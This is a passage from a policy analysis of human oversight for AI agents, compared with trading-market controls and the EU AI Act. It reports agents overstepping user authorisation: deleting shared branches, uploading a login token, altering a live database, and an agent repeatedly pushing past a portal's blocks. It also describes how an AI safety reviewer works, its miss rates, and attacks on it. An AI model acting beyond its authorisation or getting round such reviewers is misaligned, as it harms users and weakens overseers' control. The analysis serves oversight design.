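Demirer and colleagues model each stage as combining the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, so extra code does little to replace missing human effort. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, output is (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3), where C is the code that arrives, H is human effort, and the exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. If C and H both start at 1 and C rises by 180 per cent while H stays the same, output rises by 24 per cent. Even with unlimited code, it would rise by only 26 per cent.

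When code is this cheap to produce, a company gains a great deal from removing a human step but almost nothing from writing more code. A law requiring human review would therefore cost more to obey as agents improved. However, Demirer and colleagues do not separate review from other human work, and some of the unreleased code may not be worth releasing. They found no increase in total use of newly launched apps in any of the four app marketplaces they examined.

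### "Clean up old branches"

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on the code, which a programmer can keep on their own computer or share on a server. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected those that matched a pattern, and deleted them, though the user may have meant only the ones on their own computer.

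Code review could not have prevented the deletion of the shared branches, because the agent proposed no change to the code. User approval could have, if the user had read the command closely enough to see that it applied to the server. But the user had just asked for a clean-up and would have been expecting a command that deleted branches. Denying the agent permission to delete shared branches would have prevented the deletion without relying on anyone's attention. A colleague with a copy of a lost branch could have restored it, if somebody noticed it was missing.

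In other cases from the log, one agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic describes the agents as overeager, meaning they were trying to do the job but went beyond what the user had authorised. OpenAI's agent did much the same in the Medicare portal.

Even a very low error rate adds up over a long task. If, for example, each action has a 0.1 per cent chance of being a harmful error and the errors are independent, the chance that 1,000 actions include at least one is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. The table shows how that chance changes if a reviewer stops some of the errors, using catch rates from Anthropic's tests, including those of an AI reviewer.

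| Reviewer | Harmful actions stopped | Chance that at least one of 1,000 actions does harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 63% |
| Human testers in Anthropic's experiment | 13.6% | 58% |
| AI reviewer, same dangerous commands | 89% | 10% |
| AI reviewer, real overeager actions | 83% | 16% |

Real errors tend to come in clusters, because an agent that misunderstands its instructions may make several related mistakes. For the same average error rate, clustering means that fewer tasks go wrong, but the failures are worse.

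### Asking only about what people cannot undo

If people stop reading approval requests because they get too many, one remedy is to send fewer. Anthropic estimated in February that only 0.8 per cent of agent actions on its programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If agents needed approval only for those, a task with 1,000 actions would produce about eight requests.

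Showing people fewer requests would help, but probably not enough. The testers in Anthropic's experiment missed more than four-fifths of the dangerous commands even early in a session, when they had seen few requests. People also need to understand what they are approving. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval requests in commercial products display a raw command on a single line, although users learn much more from previews of edits and summaries of plans. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that each request show whether the user could recover from the action.

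Some evidence suggests that better information helps. Wu and colleagues report that programmers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of code changes were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands and access to secret files. But programmers who inspect these comparisons may simply be more careful in general.

Someone also has to decide which actions are irreversible. Anthropic had Claude make the February estimate from the context of each action, and that context was often incomplete. Uploading code to a company's private store is routine, but uploading the same code to a public site is an irreversible leak. A regulator could list obvious cases, such as payments, deletions without a backup and messages to outsiders, but not every command whose effect depends on where the agent runs it.

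### Permissions and rollback

Restricting an agent's permissions limits the damage it can do even when nobody is watching it work. A company can run the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment with access only to chosen files and websites, so that any damage from its mistakes stays inside. Financial markets use automatic limits for a similar reason.

Useful work keeps requiring exceptions to the sandbox. Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new ability, and says that network access weakens the isolation. An agent that repairs a website may need access to the site's database, its payment provider and a repository of software packages. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* adds that a sandbox protects only as well as its owner has configured it.

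Users could write the permission rules themselves. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes that a permission set in advance may not fit a later situation. The broad rules that Claude Code users have written suggest a more basic problem, which is that many people write rules to stop the approval requests rather than to control the agent. A deployer can prevent this by setting limits that its employees cannot loosen, and a law could reasonably require it to do so.

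Rollback, which means restoring an earlier state, works well for code because programmers already record each version. It makes other checks less urgent, since a bad edit wastes only the time needed to find and reverse it. Rollback can also work for databases if the company keeps backups that the agent cannot delete. But nobody can roll back a leaked password or a payment that a criminal has already withdrawn. Rollback also requires someone to notice the error, and only 20 per cent of the programmers in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited what their agents did.

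### Another AI as the reviewer

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made an AI reviewer, called auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. In late October it began extending the change to most of its Claude apps. The reviewer allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, and the agent looks for another way when it is blocked. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

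*How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the original design. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the actions the agent wants to take. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that a persuasive but wrong justification cannot sway the decision. It also withholds the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker may have hidden instructions. A fast first pass flags suspicious actions, and a slower second pass examines only those.

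The second pass reduced the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent, but raised the share of real overeager actions let through from 6.6 to 17 per cent. Anthropic had only 52 such overeager actions to test, so the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the code's shared history.

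In the later experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, or 89 per cent, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that auto mode had allowed, so using both would have caught 943. For commands of this kind, adding a person to every decision would have added almost no safety.

Anthropic's other evidence is weaker. In real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But an AI model graded the harm, and users choose their mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In an outside test of hidden instructions, none of 720 attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. The same models resisted almost all of the attacks without auto mode, so the test is little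 evidence of what the reviewer added. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the reviewer itself, which still missed 7 per cent of the attacks after Anthropic had strengthened it.

So AI review looks better than the inattentive human approval it replaces, at least for obvious dangers, but it may be worse than careful human review. Anthropic wrote that someone who checks every action carefully would arguably lose safety by switching to the original version, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. An AI reviewer from the same developer as the agent may also share the agent's blind spots. If thousands of companies use one reviewer, a single flaw exposes all of them, whereas inattentive humans fail at different times.

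Anthropic has a commercial motive too. It advertises that business users of auto mode complete about 25 per cent more pull requests. The company designed the reviewer, ran or commissioned the tests, and profits when customers let agents run for longer, though that does not make its safety results wrong.

### Relaxing approval step by step

Under graduated approval, an agent starts with close supervision and gains autonomy as its record improves, while people keep control of the riskiest actions. This focuses reviewers' limited attention where an error would do the most harm. Employers treat new staff in a similar way. Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026) report in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* that the World Economic Forum takes a similar view, that oversight should be in proportion to an agent's autonomy.

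The danger is that owners relax human approval in steps that each look reasonable, and nobody examines the combined result. Saxena, in *Agentic AI Governance Lessons from Financial Services*, describes payment agents that began by flagging unusual transactions for a person to handle. The agents were reliable, so their owners relaxed the confirmation requirements. The owners then raised the limits because there was a business case for more autonomy, and connected the agents to more systems for new uses. Eighteen months later, a system with the powers of a high-risk deployment was still under the rules for a cautious pilot, and according to Saxena, nobody had decided that it should be.

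This account is based on conversations with unnamed banks and payment networks and does not count how often the pattern occurs. Saxena's employer, the Responsible AI Institute, also promotes its own risk-classification tool as the remedy. But the coding data show something similar. In mid-2026, the share of Claude Code users with standing approval rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Wu and colleagues found that programmers who granted more autonomy also tended to approve actions with less scrutiny, and found no sign that they used more safeguards to compensate.

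Graduated approval therefore needs a rule for moving between grades. Saxena wants a new risk assessment whenever an agent gains materially more authority, tools or data. Joshi and colleagues propose storing the limits in a policy system outside the model, so that a team could not raise them without a higher authority's consent. Their prototype can enforce such limits and record which version of the rules applied to each action, but it does not yet include the procedure for delegating and approving changes. US bank regulators' April 2026 guidance on managing model risk does not supply such a rule either. It excludes agentic AI, although it leaves each bank responsible for governing these systems.

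A formal sign-off could become another request that a busy manager approves without reading. But it would at least be a rare decision about a whole system, recorded with the manager's name and the date, and an investigator could ask the manager what evidence supported it.

Anthropic argued in February that it was too early for laws to prescribe a form of oversight. It wrote that requiring people to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The company has an interest in that conclusion, but the approval data support it. A law could instead require a result. Deployers would plant harmless imitations of dangerous requests among real requests, as Anthropic did with its testers, and report how many the human or automated reviewer stopped. The regulator would have to choose the imitations, because a company could make its reviewer look good by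 planting only obvious ones. Some should resemble the deletion of the shared branches, which looked like exactly what the user had asked for.

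## Automated trading: limits built into the market instead of human checks

A programmer can read a coding agent's command before approving it, but nobody can check each order from a trading program that makes more than a thousand trades a second. Financial regulators instead require firms to build limits into the software that sends orders to an exchange, so that it rejects bad orders before they arrive. People still authorise new programs, respond to alarms and decide when to switch a system back on.

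### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker in New Jersey, handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Its order router split customers' orders into smaller ones where necessary and sent them to exchanges. On 1 August 2012 the router went out of control. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, traces the failure to code that Knight had stopped using in 2003.

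The old code, Power Peg, sent out small orders until a counter showed the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router, which left Power Peg unable to stop when an order was complete, but Knight did not retest it. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that was meant to replace Power Peg and used the same software switch. A technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

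When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. The router responded to 212 customer orders by sending millions of small ones, which led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second. By then Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own, and it lost more than $460 million on these positions. The trading also affected other investors, as the price of 37 stocks moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading in them.

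Knight's staff had several chances to stop this. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alarms and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring tool did not display the limit, raise an alarm or stop the orders. If the unwanted position had grown at a steady rate, it would have passed $2 million in less than a second. Engineers then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

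Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and to hire an independent consultant, without admitting or denying the findings. The penalty was less than 3 per cent of what the mistake had already cost the firm.

### Checks before an order goes out

Knight broke the Market Access Rule, or Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC had adopted in November 2010. Knight's was the first case the SEC brought under the rule, according to the SEC (2013). The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), applies to brokers with access to an exchange. Their controls must reject orders that would take a customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit, orders with an implausible price or size, and orders that look like duplicates. The broker must manage these financial controls itself, even when a customer's software generates the orders, and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

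The rule contains no dollar figures, because a sensible limit for a large bank would be far too high for a small broker. This lets it apply to different kinds of firms, but each firm has to find its own weak points. Knight's compliance staff listed the firm's existing controls, confirmed that they worked, and concluded that Knight complied, without considering what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. In October 2011, before that malfunction, one of Knight's desks had traded on test data by mistake and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that particular fault but did not review its controls as a whole.

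The EU's rules are more specific. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* sets technical standards for firms that trade by algorithm, and several of its requirements address failures very similar to those at Knight.

| Knight in 2012 | The EU standard |
|---|---|
| Nobody retested Power Peg after Knight moved its counter | Firms test new and substantially updated algorithms away from the live market |
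| The router kept sending orders that customers no longer needed | A throttle disables the system after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated employee turns it back on |
| The monitoring tool raised no alarms | Staff receive an alert within five seconds of unexpected trading |
| Staff had no procedure for an emergency and tried repairs while orders kept going out | The firm can immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders |

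Firms must also cap the price, value and size of orders and the number of messages they send. An employee can send a blocked order only in exceptional circumstances, after the firm's risk staff have verified it and a designated person has authorised it. A firm that buys its trading software from a supplier remains fully responsible for meeting the standard.

The cancel function, which the regulation calls "kill functionality", resembles the stop button that Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires for high-risk AI systems. However, it cannot reverse a trade that has already happened. Knight's eventual loss averaged about $10 million per minute of trading, so even a quick decision to press the button would have been expensive. The throttle is more useful against this kind of fault because it takes effect without a human decision. It also puts Osogami's limit on actions into practice, and the unit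 is easy to define here because a trading firm can count executions.

Exchanges provide a second layer of protection. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires them to have policies for suspending a member's access and for making members use their own cancel functions. The text published by Better Regulation also includes a limit on how many orders each member may send per second, and lets the exchange cancel a member's orders itself in some circumstances.

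### Citigroup's $444 billion mistake

Ten years after Knight's failure, a trader at Citigroup's main London trading firm meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order worth $444 billion. According to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA, 2024), a British regulator, Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of the order. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm that began selling it in portions. The trader noticed and cancelled the order about 15 minutes later, after the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares and some European share indices had dropped sharply for a few minutes.

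The order triggered both hard blocks, which stop an order and leave the trader no way to override them, and soft blocks, which are warnings the trader can dismiss. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises large banks and investment firms, reports that the order produced 711 alerts, 65 of them hard blocks. The alerts all appeared in one pop-up window that showed 18 lines at a time, and the trader could dismiss the soft blocks without scrolling through the rest. The desk had no hard block on the total value of an order, although Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York did. The regulator says such a block would have stopped the whole order.

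Human monitoring was little better. One team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. Another team was on leave, and its replacements did not react to 284 alerts about orders above the maximum size.

In this one incident, the limits that nobody could override stopped more than half of the order, and the warnings stopped none of it. This is good evidence that hard limits work better than warnings, though weaker evidence that Citigroup's limits were adequate. Only about 0.3 per cent of the mistaken order was sold, but much of the reason is that the algorithm spread its sales over the day and the trader eventually saw the mistake. A faster algorithm could have sold far more in 15 minutes.

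A limit can also cause problems. In May 2018 Citigroup had to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares for a client at the closing price, so the two orders would cancel out. The exchange rejected both because they exceeded its cap of €20 million per order. Staff noticed the rejected purchase in time, but not the rejected sale. They split the purchase in two and sent the first half before the close. Without a matching sale, it pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning. The cap had blocked two orders that were safe together, and staff could get round it by splitting one of them.

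Nobody can tell from cases like these how many accidents such limits prevent, because regulators publish long accounts of failures, while a limit that rejects a mistyped order leaves no public trace. The two UK regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million, and 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised on the case, describes it as the Prudential Regulation Authority's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules. A single action could mean that most firms comply or that the regulator rarely acts. The regulator had repeatedly criticised Citigroup's trading controls in the four years before the incident.

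### An agent with a browser and a payment card

Automatic limits depend on features of financial markets that most other settings lack. These features would be missing, for example, if a small company gave an agent a web browser and a payment card and asked it to organise a staff conference.

A trading program can place, change or cancel an order. Each order lists what to trade, how much and at what price, so control software can check every field. The conference agent, by contrast, mostly clicks and types. A click on "Confirm" might reserve a room, accept a contract or send the guest list to a stranger, and software would have to interpret the page to tell which. That would take another AI model, which would make mistakes of its own, as Anthropic's reviewer for coding agents does.

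Money is easier to control. The company can limit the card to $5,000 in total and $500 per payment, whatever the agent decides to buy. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), an FCA-commissioned study of AI in retail finance, reports that payments firms are developing spending controls for agents, and records that link each payment to the agent and the customer's consent. But a spending limit would not stop the agent from leaking the guests' medical needs or accepting a contract with a $20,000 cancellation fee. Nor would it have stopped OpenAI's agent, which spent nothing in the Medicare portal. A limit on how many times an agent can be refused before it must stop might have worked, since the portal blocked that agent repeatedly before it got in. The limit would have to be fairly high, because an agent looking for a hotel will often be refused for innocent reasons.

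Brokers need a licence, which gives the regulator a list of firms to inspect and a way to put a reckless one out of business. A company doesn't need a licence to let an agent book hotels, and if the agent runs on an open-weight model, the card issuer may be the only regulated firm involved. Brokers also tend to lose money from their own mistakes, as Knight did, so they have a reason to set sensible limits even without a regulator. But much of the damage from a careless conference agent would fall on the guests.

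Finally, every order has to pass through a broker that is a member of the exchange. A client cannot loosen the broker's limits, and the exchange can disconnect the broker. An AI agent using a browser has no such intermediary and reaches millions of websites directly. The company could confine its agent to a sandbox and send all its traffic through one checkpoint, but it could also lift the checkpoint's limits whenever the work required it, and a criminal would not set up a checkpoint.

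The card payment is the part of the agent's work that most resembles a trade. It has an amount, and a licensed bank handles it and can refuse it without understanding what the agent is doing. A legislator could therefore regulate the payment channel instead of the agent. The same approach could work for other narrow channels, for example by requiring email providers to cap the number of messages an agent sends. Existing law does not yet fit even payments well. Mills notes that payment rules are written as if a human approves each transaction, and expects customers instead to approve payments in advance, within limits they can withdraw. Such limits would not cover what an agent discloses, agrees to or breaks into.

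### The senior manager

UK finance combines automatic limits with personal responsibility for managers. Under the Senior Managers Regime, a firm assigns each important area of its business to a named person, whom the FCA must approve. That manager must take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches of the rules and can face a personal penalty for failing to do so. Mills sees this as a safeguard in a technological race, because a firm can treat a fine as a cost of growing fast, but a manager cannot pass personal responsibility on to the firm.

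The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)*, published on 6 July 2026, considers how well the regime will cope with agents. The regulator's board asked Sheldon Mills, an executive director, to lead it. The review uses the same five roles as Feng and colleagues, from operator to observer, and finds that the regime works well as long as a person makes the decisions, even on an AI system's recommendation. Oversight becomes harder once the person only approves what the system has prepared. When the person merely observes, a manager may struggle to prove that anyone had "meaningful human control", and the regulator may be unable to identify who was responsible in practice.

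Mills does not propose to change the regime. The firms that responded did not want it changed, but they did want to know which steps count as reasonable. Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026) notes that Parliament's Treasury Committee had already called in January 2026 for practical guidance on this by the end of the year. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the FCA planned a guide to good and poor practice for later in 2026. But the review itself does not try to settle which steps are reasonable, and in *The Mills Review*, the law firm CMS does not expect the coming reforms of the regime to do so either.

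### Knowledge and control

Guidance alone may not close the gap. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that regulation holds a person responsible on the assumption that the person both knows the risks of what they do and can control them at the same time. An agent weakens that assumption because it chooses its own means to a goal, may behave differently in similar cases, and cannot reliably explain afterwards why it acted.

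The supply chain weakens this accountability further. Suppose a bank uses an agent to decide which borrowers in arrears may pause their repayments. A developer trained the underlying model, and a software company adapted it for banks. After the developer updates the model, the agent starts refusing borrowers who write in broken English. The developer didn't know about the bank's borrowers, the software company had tested an earlier version, and the bank didn't know the model had changed. The bank's senior manager answers for the result, even though all three companies may have acted sensibly.

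One reply is that the bank chose to delegate the decision and should bear the consequences. The bank saves money by using the agent and could have tested it more thoroughly, bought insurance or kept human staff, while the borrowers had no such choice. Regulators already reason this way. When the Dutch tax authority's scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters, the authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. Reed and colleagues recount that the Dutch data protection regulator rejected that defence, because an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output takes on responsibility for it.

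Reed and colleagues answer that the law does not make people responsible for everything their tools and representatives do. Liability for a faulty machine, for instance, depends on whether its owner could foresee the fault and what precautions the owner took. If nobody could foresee what the agent would do, comparing it to a tool doesn't settle who is responsible.

The Knight case suggests that a firm can have a duty to contain failures it cannot predict. Nobody at Knight foresaw that a technician would miss a server, but the SEC still penalised the firm for having no limit that would have stopped the orders, whatever caused them. The SEC did not have to prove that anyone had foreseen the mistake or that Knight intended the trades, whereas a prosecutor would have to prove intent under Australia's computer crime law. Such a duty works best where there is something to cap. The bank in the example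 could set an alarm for a sudden jump in refusals, but the alarm would probably miss a change that affected only a small group of borrowers.

The reply is also a better argument for holding the bank responsible than for holding its manager responsible. Making the bank compensate borrowers for an unforeseeable error is fair enough, since it can spread the cost, but punishing an individual for an error that no reasonable check would have revealed is harder to defend. The regime requires only reasonable steps, so it does not go that far, but managers cannot rely on that protection until they know what the steps are.

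Reed and colleagues would keep the bank primarily responsible and extend some duties to its suppliers. Banks could demand information and access through their contracts, as FCA rules already require when they outsource computing. The Treasury could also designate major AI developers as "critical third parties", a status for suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. Designated suppliers have to assess themselves every year and take part in tests of how they would handle a crisis. Designation would help if a widely used model broke down, but it would do less for the borrowers in the example, because a model can treat a small group unfairly without threatening the financial system. Many suppliers are also foreign, and their governments may object.

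The article proposes that an AI system should make decisions at least as well as a human would in the same situation. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a similar standard, "careful and competent human drivers". A bank could compare the agent's decisions with those of experienced staff. But an average can mislead, because staff make different mistakes from one another, while an agent may repeat one mistake with every borrower of a certain kind.

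The third remedy is to supervise agents while they work. Human reviewers would have live access to records and possibly the power to suspend a system, and regulators would use AI to search for patterns across firms. Mills recommends that the FCA adopt such a system. One reason is that many firms rely on the same few models, so their agents may all make the same decision at once. Together they could move the market even if each firm stayed within its own limits.

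Microsoft, which sells AI and cloud services to banks, funded the research through a project at Queen Mary University of London. The conclusions do not obviously favour the company, since new duties for suppliers would apply to it. But the article suggests that AI providers' staff might analyse risks to the whole financial system in place of the regulator, because they are the most likely to have the expertise. That would give suppliers considerable influence over their own supervision.

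Leaving responsibility unsettled also has a drawback. The Mills Review, as Freshfields reads it, predicts that firms will demand human confirmation at each step of a transaction if they cannot tell who would pay for an outside agent's mistake. Customers would then face a stream of approval requests like those programmers have learned to click through.

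## The EU AI Act: a law drafted before agents were in wide use

The EU's AI Act covers AI in almost every industry, and most of its requirements are far more general than the EU trading rule that requires firms to alert their staff to unexpected trading within five seconds. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed the Act in April 2021, a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT and almost four years before agents could book flights for ordinary customers. The Act has no legal category called "agent", but it still applies to agents, including those that foreign companies sell in the EU or whose output people use there. Companies and regulators have to work out how it applies.

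### Duties based on purpose

The Act classifies an AI system mainly by what its provider intends it to do. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk.

| Level of risk | Examples | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring; apps that generate sexual images of people without their consent | The Act bans the practice |
| High | Sorting job applications, scoring exams, deciding who gets a loan | The provider must manage risks, keep documentation and design for human oversight |
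| Limited | Chatbots, generated images | People must be able to tell that they are dealing with AI |
| Minimal | Spam filters | No specific duties |

A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device, or if it is intended for use in one of eight areas. These are biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

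A system's autonomy does not determine its risk class under the Act. A simple program that ranks job applications is high-risk, while an agent that plans and books a month of business travel without supervision is not. The OpenAI agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal was looking up spending figures. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) places research agents of that kind among the lower-risk uses unless their results feed into high-risk decisions. Autonomy matters once a system is classed as high-risk, because its oversight must then suit its level of autonomy.

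General-purpose models did not fit this scheme because they have no single purpose, so legislators added separate rules for them late in the negotiations. Every provider of such a model must document it and summarise its training data. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", must also test them, report serious incidents and protect them against theft. An agent is therefore usually subject to two sets of rules, one for the model and one for the system built on it, and the duties may fall on different companies.

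A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how model providers can meet their duties. Its safety chapter requires them to assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also test how a model behaves when it has tools and pursues a goal over many steps, so the code deals with agents more directly than the Act does. Signing is voluntary. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) counts 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta has refused to sign.

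### An office agent with a new job

Suppose a company buys an office agent from a software firm, which built it on another developer's model. The agent reads employees' calendars and writes to people outside the company to arrange meetings. At this stage the Act requires little more than telling those people that they are dealing with AI.

Then a manager forwards 200 job applications to the agent and asks it to rank them and invite the top ten applicants to interview. Employment is one of the eight high-risk areas, and it includes ranking candidates. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*, guidance from an industry foundation, advises teams to review an agent's class whenever its purpose, data, tools or affected users change. Here, though, the manager moved the agent into a high-risk area with a one-sentence request, and no team had changed anything.

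Which company now has the provider's duties depends largely on what the software firm said about its product. Under draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all its materials, including instructions, contracts and terms of service. If the firm advertises the agent for any office task, the agent is high-risk from the start, even for customers who only use it to schedule meetings. A disclaimer does not change this if the firm's other materials show that recruitment is a feasible and foreseeable use.

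If the firm has consistently ruled out recruitment as a use, responsibility may pass to the employer. Under Article 25, anyone who makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose is treated as its new provider. The employer would then have to produce the technical documentation and assess whether a product it did not build complies with the Act. An amendment of June 2026 requires the original provider to supply documentation, describe known failures and give access for testing. But it exempts a provider that has "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use, so the exclusion that makes the employer responsible also lets the software firm refuse to help.

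The outcome is less clear if nobody mentions ranking. The manager might tell the agent to fill the vacancy, and the agent might decide by itself to score the applicants. The software firm did not intend that use, and the employer did not ask for it. A regulator could argue that the firm should have foreseen it, since providers of high-risk systems must consider foreseeable misuse. Nannini and colleagues advise firms in this position either to block high-risk uses technically as well as by contract, or to build the product to the high-risk standard.

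Other companies are less directly involved in the decision. The developer of the underlying model keeps its own duties, and non-binding Commission guidelines say the software firm takes on those duties only if it retrains the model using more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The firm that runs the database of applicants may have no role under the Act beyond what its contracts require, although its software affects what information the agent receives.

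Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) proposes a different way to decide who should compensate victims. Responsibility would move from the user to the developer as the agent became more autonomous, much as British law moves it from the person in a self-driving car to the manufacturer. This would work well if the agent had decided by itself to score applicants, but less well if the manager had told it to.

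Classifying AI uses by risk was difficult even before agents were in wide use. Gardhouse and colleagues cite an appliedAI Initiative study in which experts examined 106 uses of AI and could not conclusively classify nearly 40 per cent of them. The study dates from March 2023, so the experts were working with a draft of the Act and without the Commission's later guidelines, and the share might be lower today. But each of the 106 was a defined use, whereas an agent may move between several uses in a few hours. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of a legal agent that analyses leases. If a dispute over a lease goes to court, the same analysis may come close to evaluating evidence for a judge, which the Act classes as high-risk.

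### Articles 14 and 26

Once the office agent counts as high-risk, Article 14 requires its provider to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The table shows how the article's five requirements apply to ranking applicants.

| The overseer must be able to | In the example | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice malfunctions | The recruiter knows that the agent misreads some CV formats | The agent may combine tools in ways the provider never tested |
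| Stay aware of automation bias | The recruiter reads some applications before seeing the ranking | Awareness alone may not make people check more carefully |
| Interpret the output correctly | The recruiter sees why an applicant came eleventh | The agent's stated reasons may not be the real ones |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | The recruiter moves that applicant into the top ten | The agent may already have sent a rejection |
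| Intervene or stop the system safely | The recruiter halts the agent while it is writing to applicants | Some applicants have an answer and others do not |

These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider does not have to build in human approval for every action.

Article 26 requires the deployer, in this case the employer, to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and suspend it if a serious risk appears. Under another article, a rejected applicant can ask for a clear explanation of the system's part in the decision. Some deployers must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using a high-risk system. This applies mainly to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that assess creditworthiness or price certain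 insurance. A private employer ranking applicants does not have to make this assessment.

### Who has to carry out the oversight

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that these two articles leave a gap. The provider can build oversight into the system or specify measures for the deployer to put in place, but Article 26 does not expressly require the deployer to put them in place. Gardhouse and colleagues interpret the deployer's monitoring duty as passive observation, followed by suspension if something goes wrong. The deployer has the lighter duties even though it is closest to what the agent does.

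This reading is a little too strong. If the provider's instructions require a recruiter to read every application the agent rejects, a regulator could reasonably treat an employer that skips this step as breaching its duty to follow them. The gap is more serious for measures that the employer would have to build, such as a system for having a second person approve each rejection. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the duty to follow instructions clearly covers such measures. The provider also has a commercial reason to keep its instructions undemanding, because customers may prefer an agent that needs less supervision.

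They also doubt that the oversight in Article 14 is technically possible for many agents. An automatic shutdown works only if someone has specified in advance what should trigger it, which is hard when an agent works in unfamiliar situations. Article 14 also allows a person to press a stop button, which needs no preset trigger, but the person has to notice the problem in time. Some actions also can't be reversed, such as rejecting a job applicant who has read the rejection and accepted another job.

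Even a provider that wants to design good oversight may not know enough about the model to do so. The software firm needs detailed information from the model's developer to explain the agent's limits to the employer, but Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's disclosure duties too general to ensure that the firm gets it. The code of practice lists loss of control and the ability to evade oversight among the risks that developers must consider, but it does not discuss specific remedies such as emergency stops.

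Another problem is that providers assess a system before they sell it, but an agent's behaviour depends on where it is used. Gardhouse and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine. The first version lost money. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but when the *Wall Street Journal* tried it at its headquarters, the agent lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. An assessment based only on the trial in Anthropic's offices would have missed these failures. This is a single anecdote, and the journalists may have tried harder than ordinary customers to trick the agent, but some job applicants would also have a motive to trick an employer's agent.

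### The case that existing duties are enough

Nannini and colleagues think the Act deliberately leaves agents undefined. It defines an AI system as one that operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and can influence physical or virtual environments. This covers both an agent that asks before each action and one that never asks. Legislators chose to regulate systems by what they do, so that they would not have to amend the definition whenever engineers invented a new design.

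They then turn the Act's general duties into engineering requirements, starting with limits on permissions like those for coding agents. An agent that summarises emails, for example, should be able to read them but not send or delete them. An agent that performs irreversible actions may need human approval before each one if checking afterwards would leave too much risk. In the recruitment example, the agent could draft rejections but not send them. The software could hold a doubtful rejection for a recruiter and let the agent continue with work that does not depend on it.

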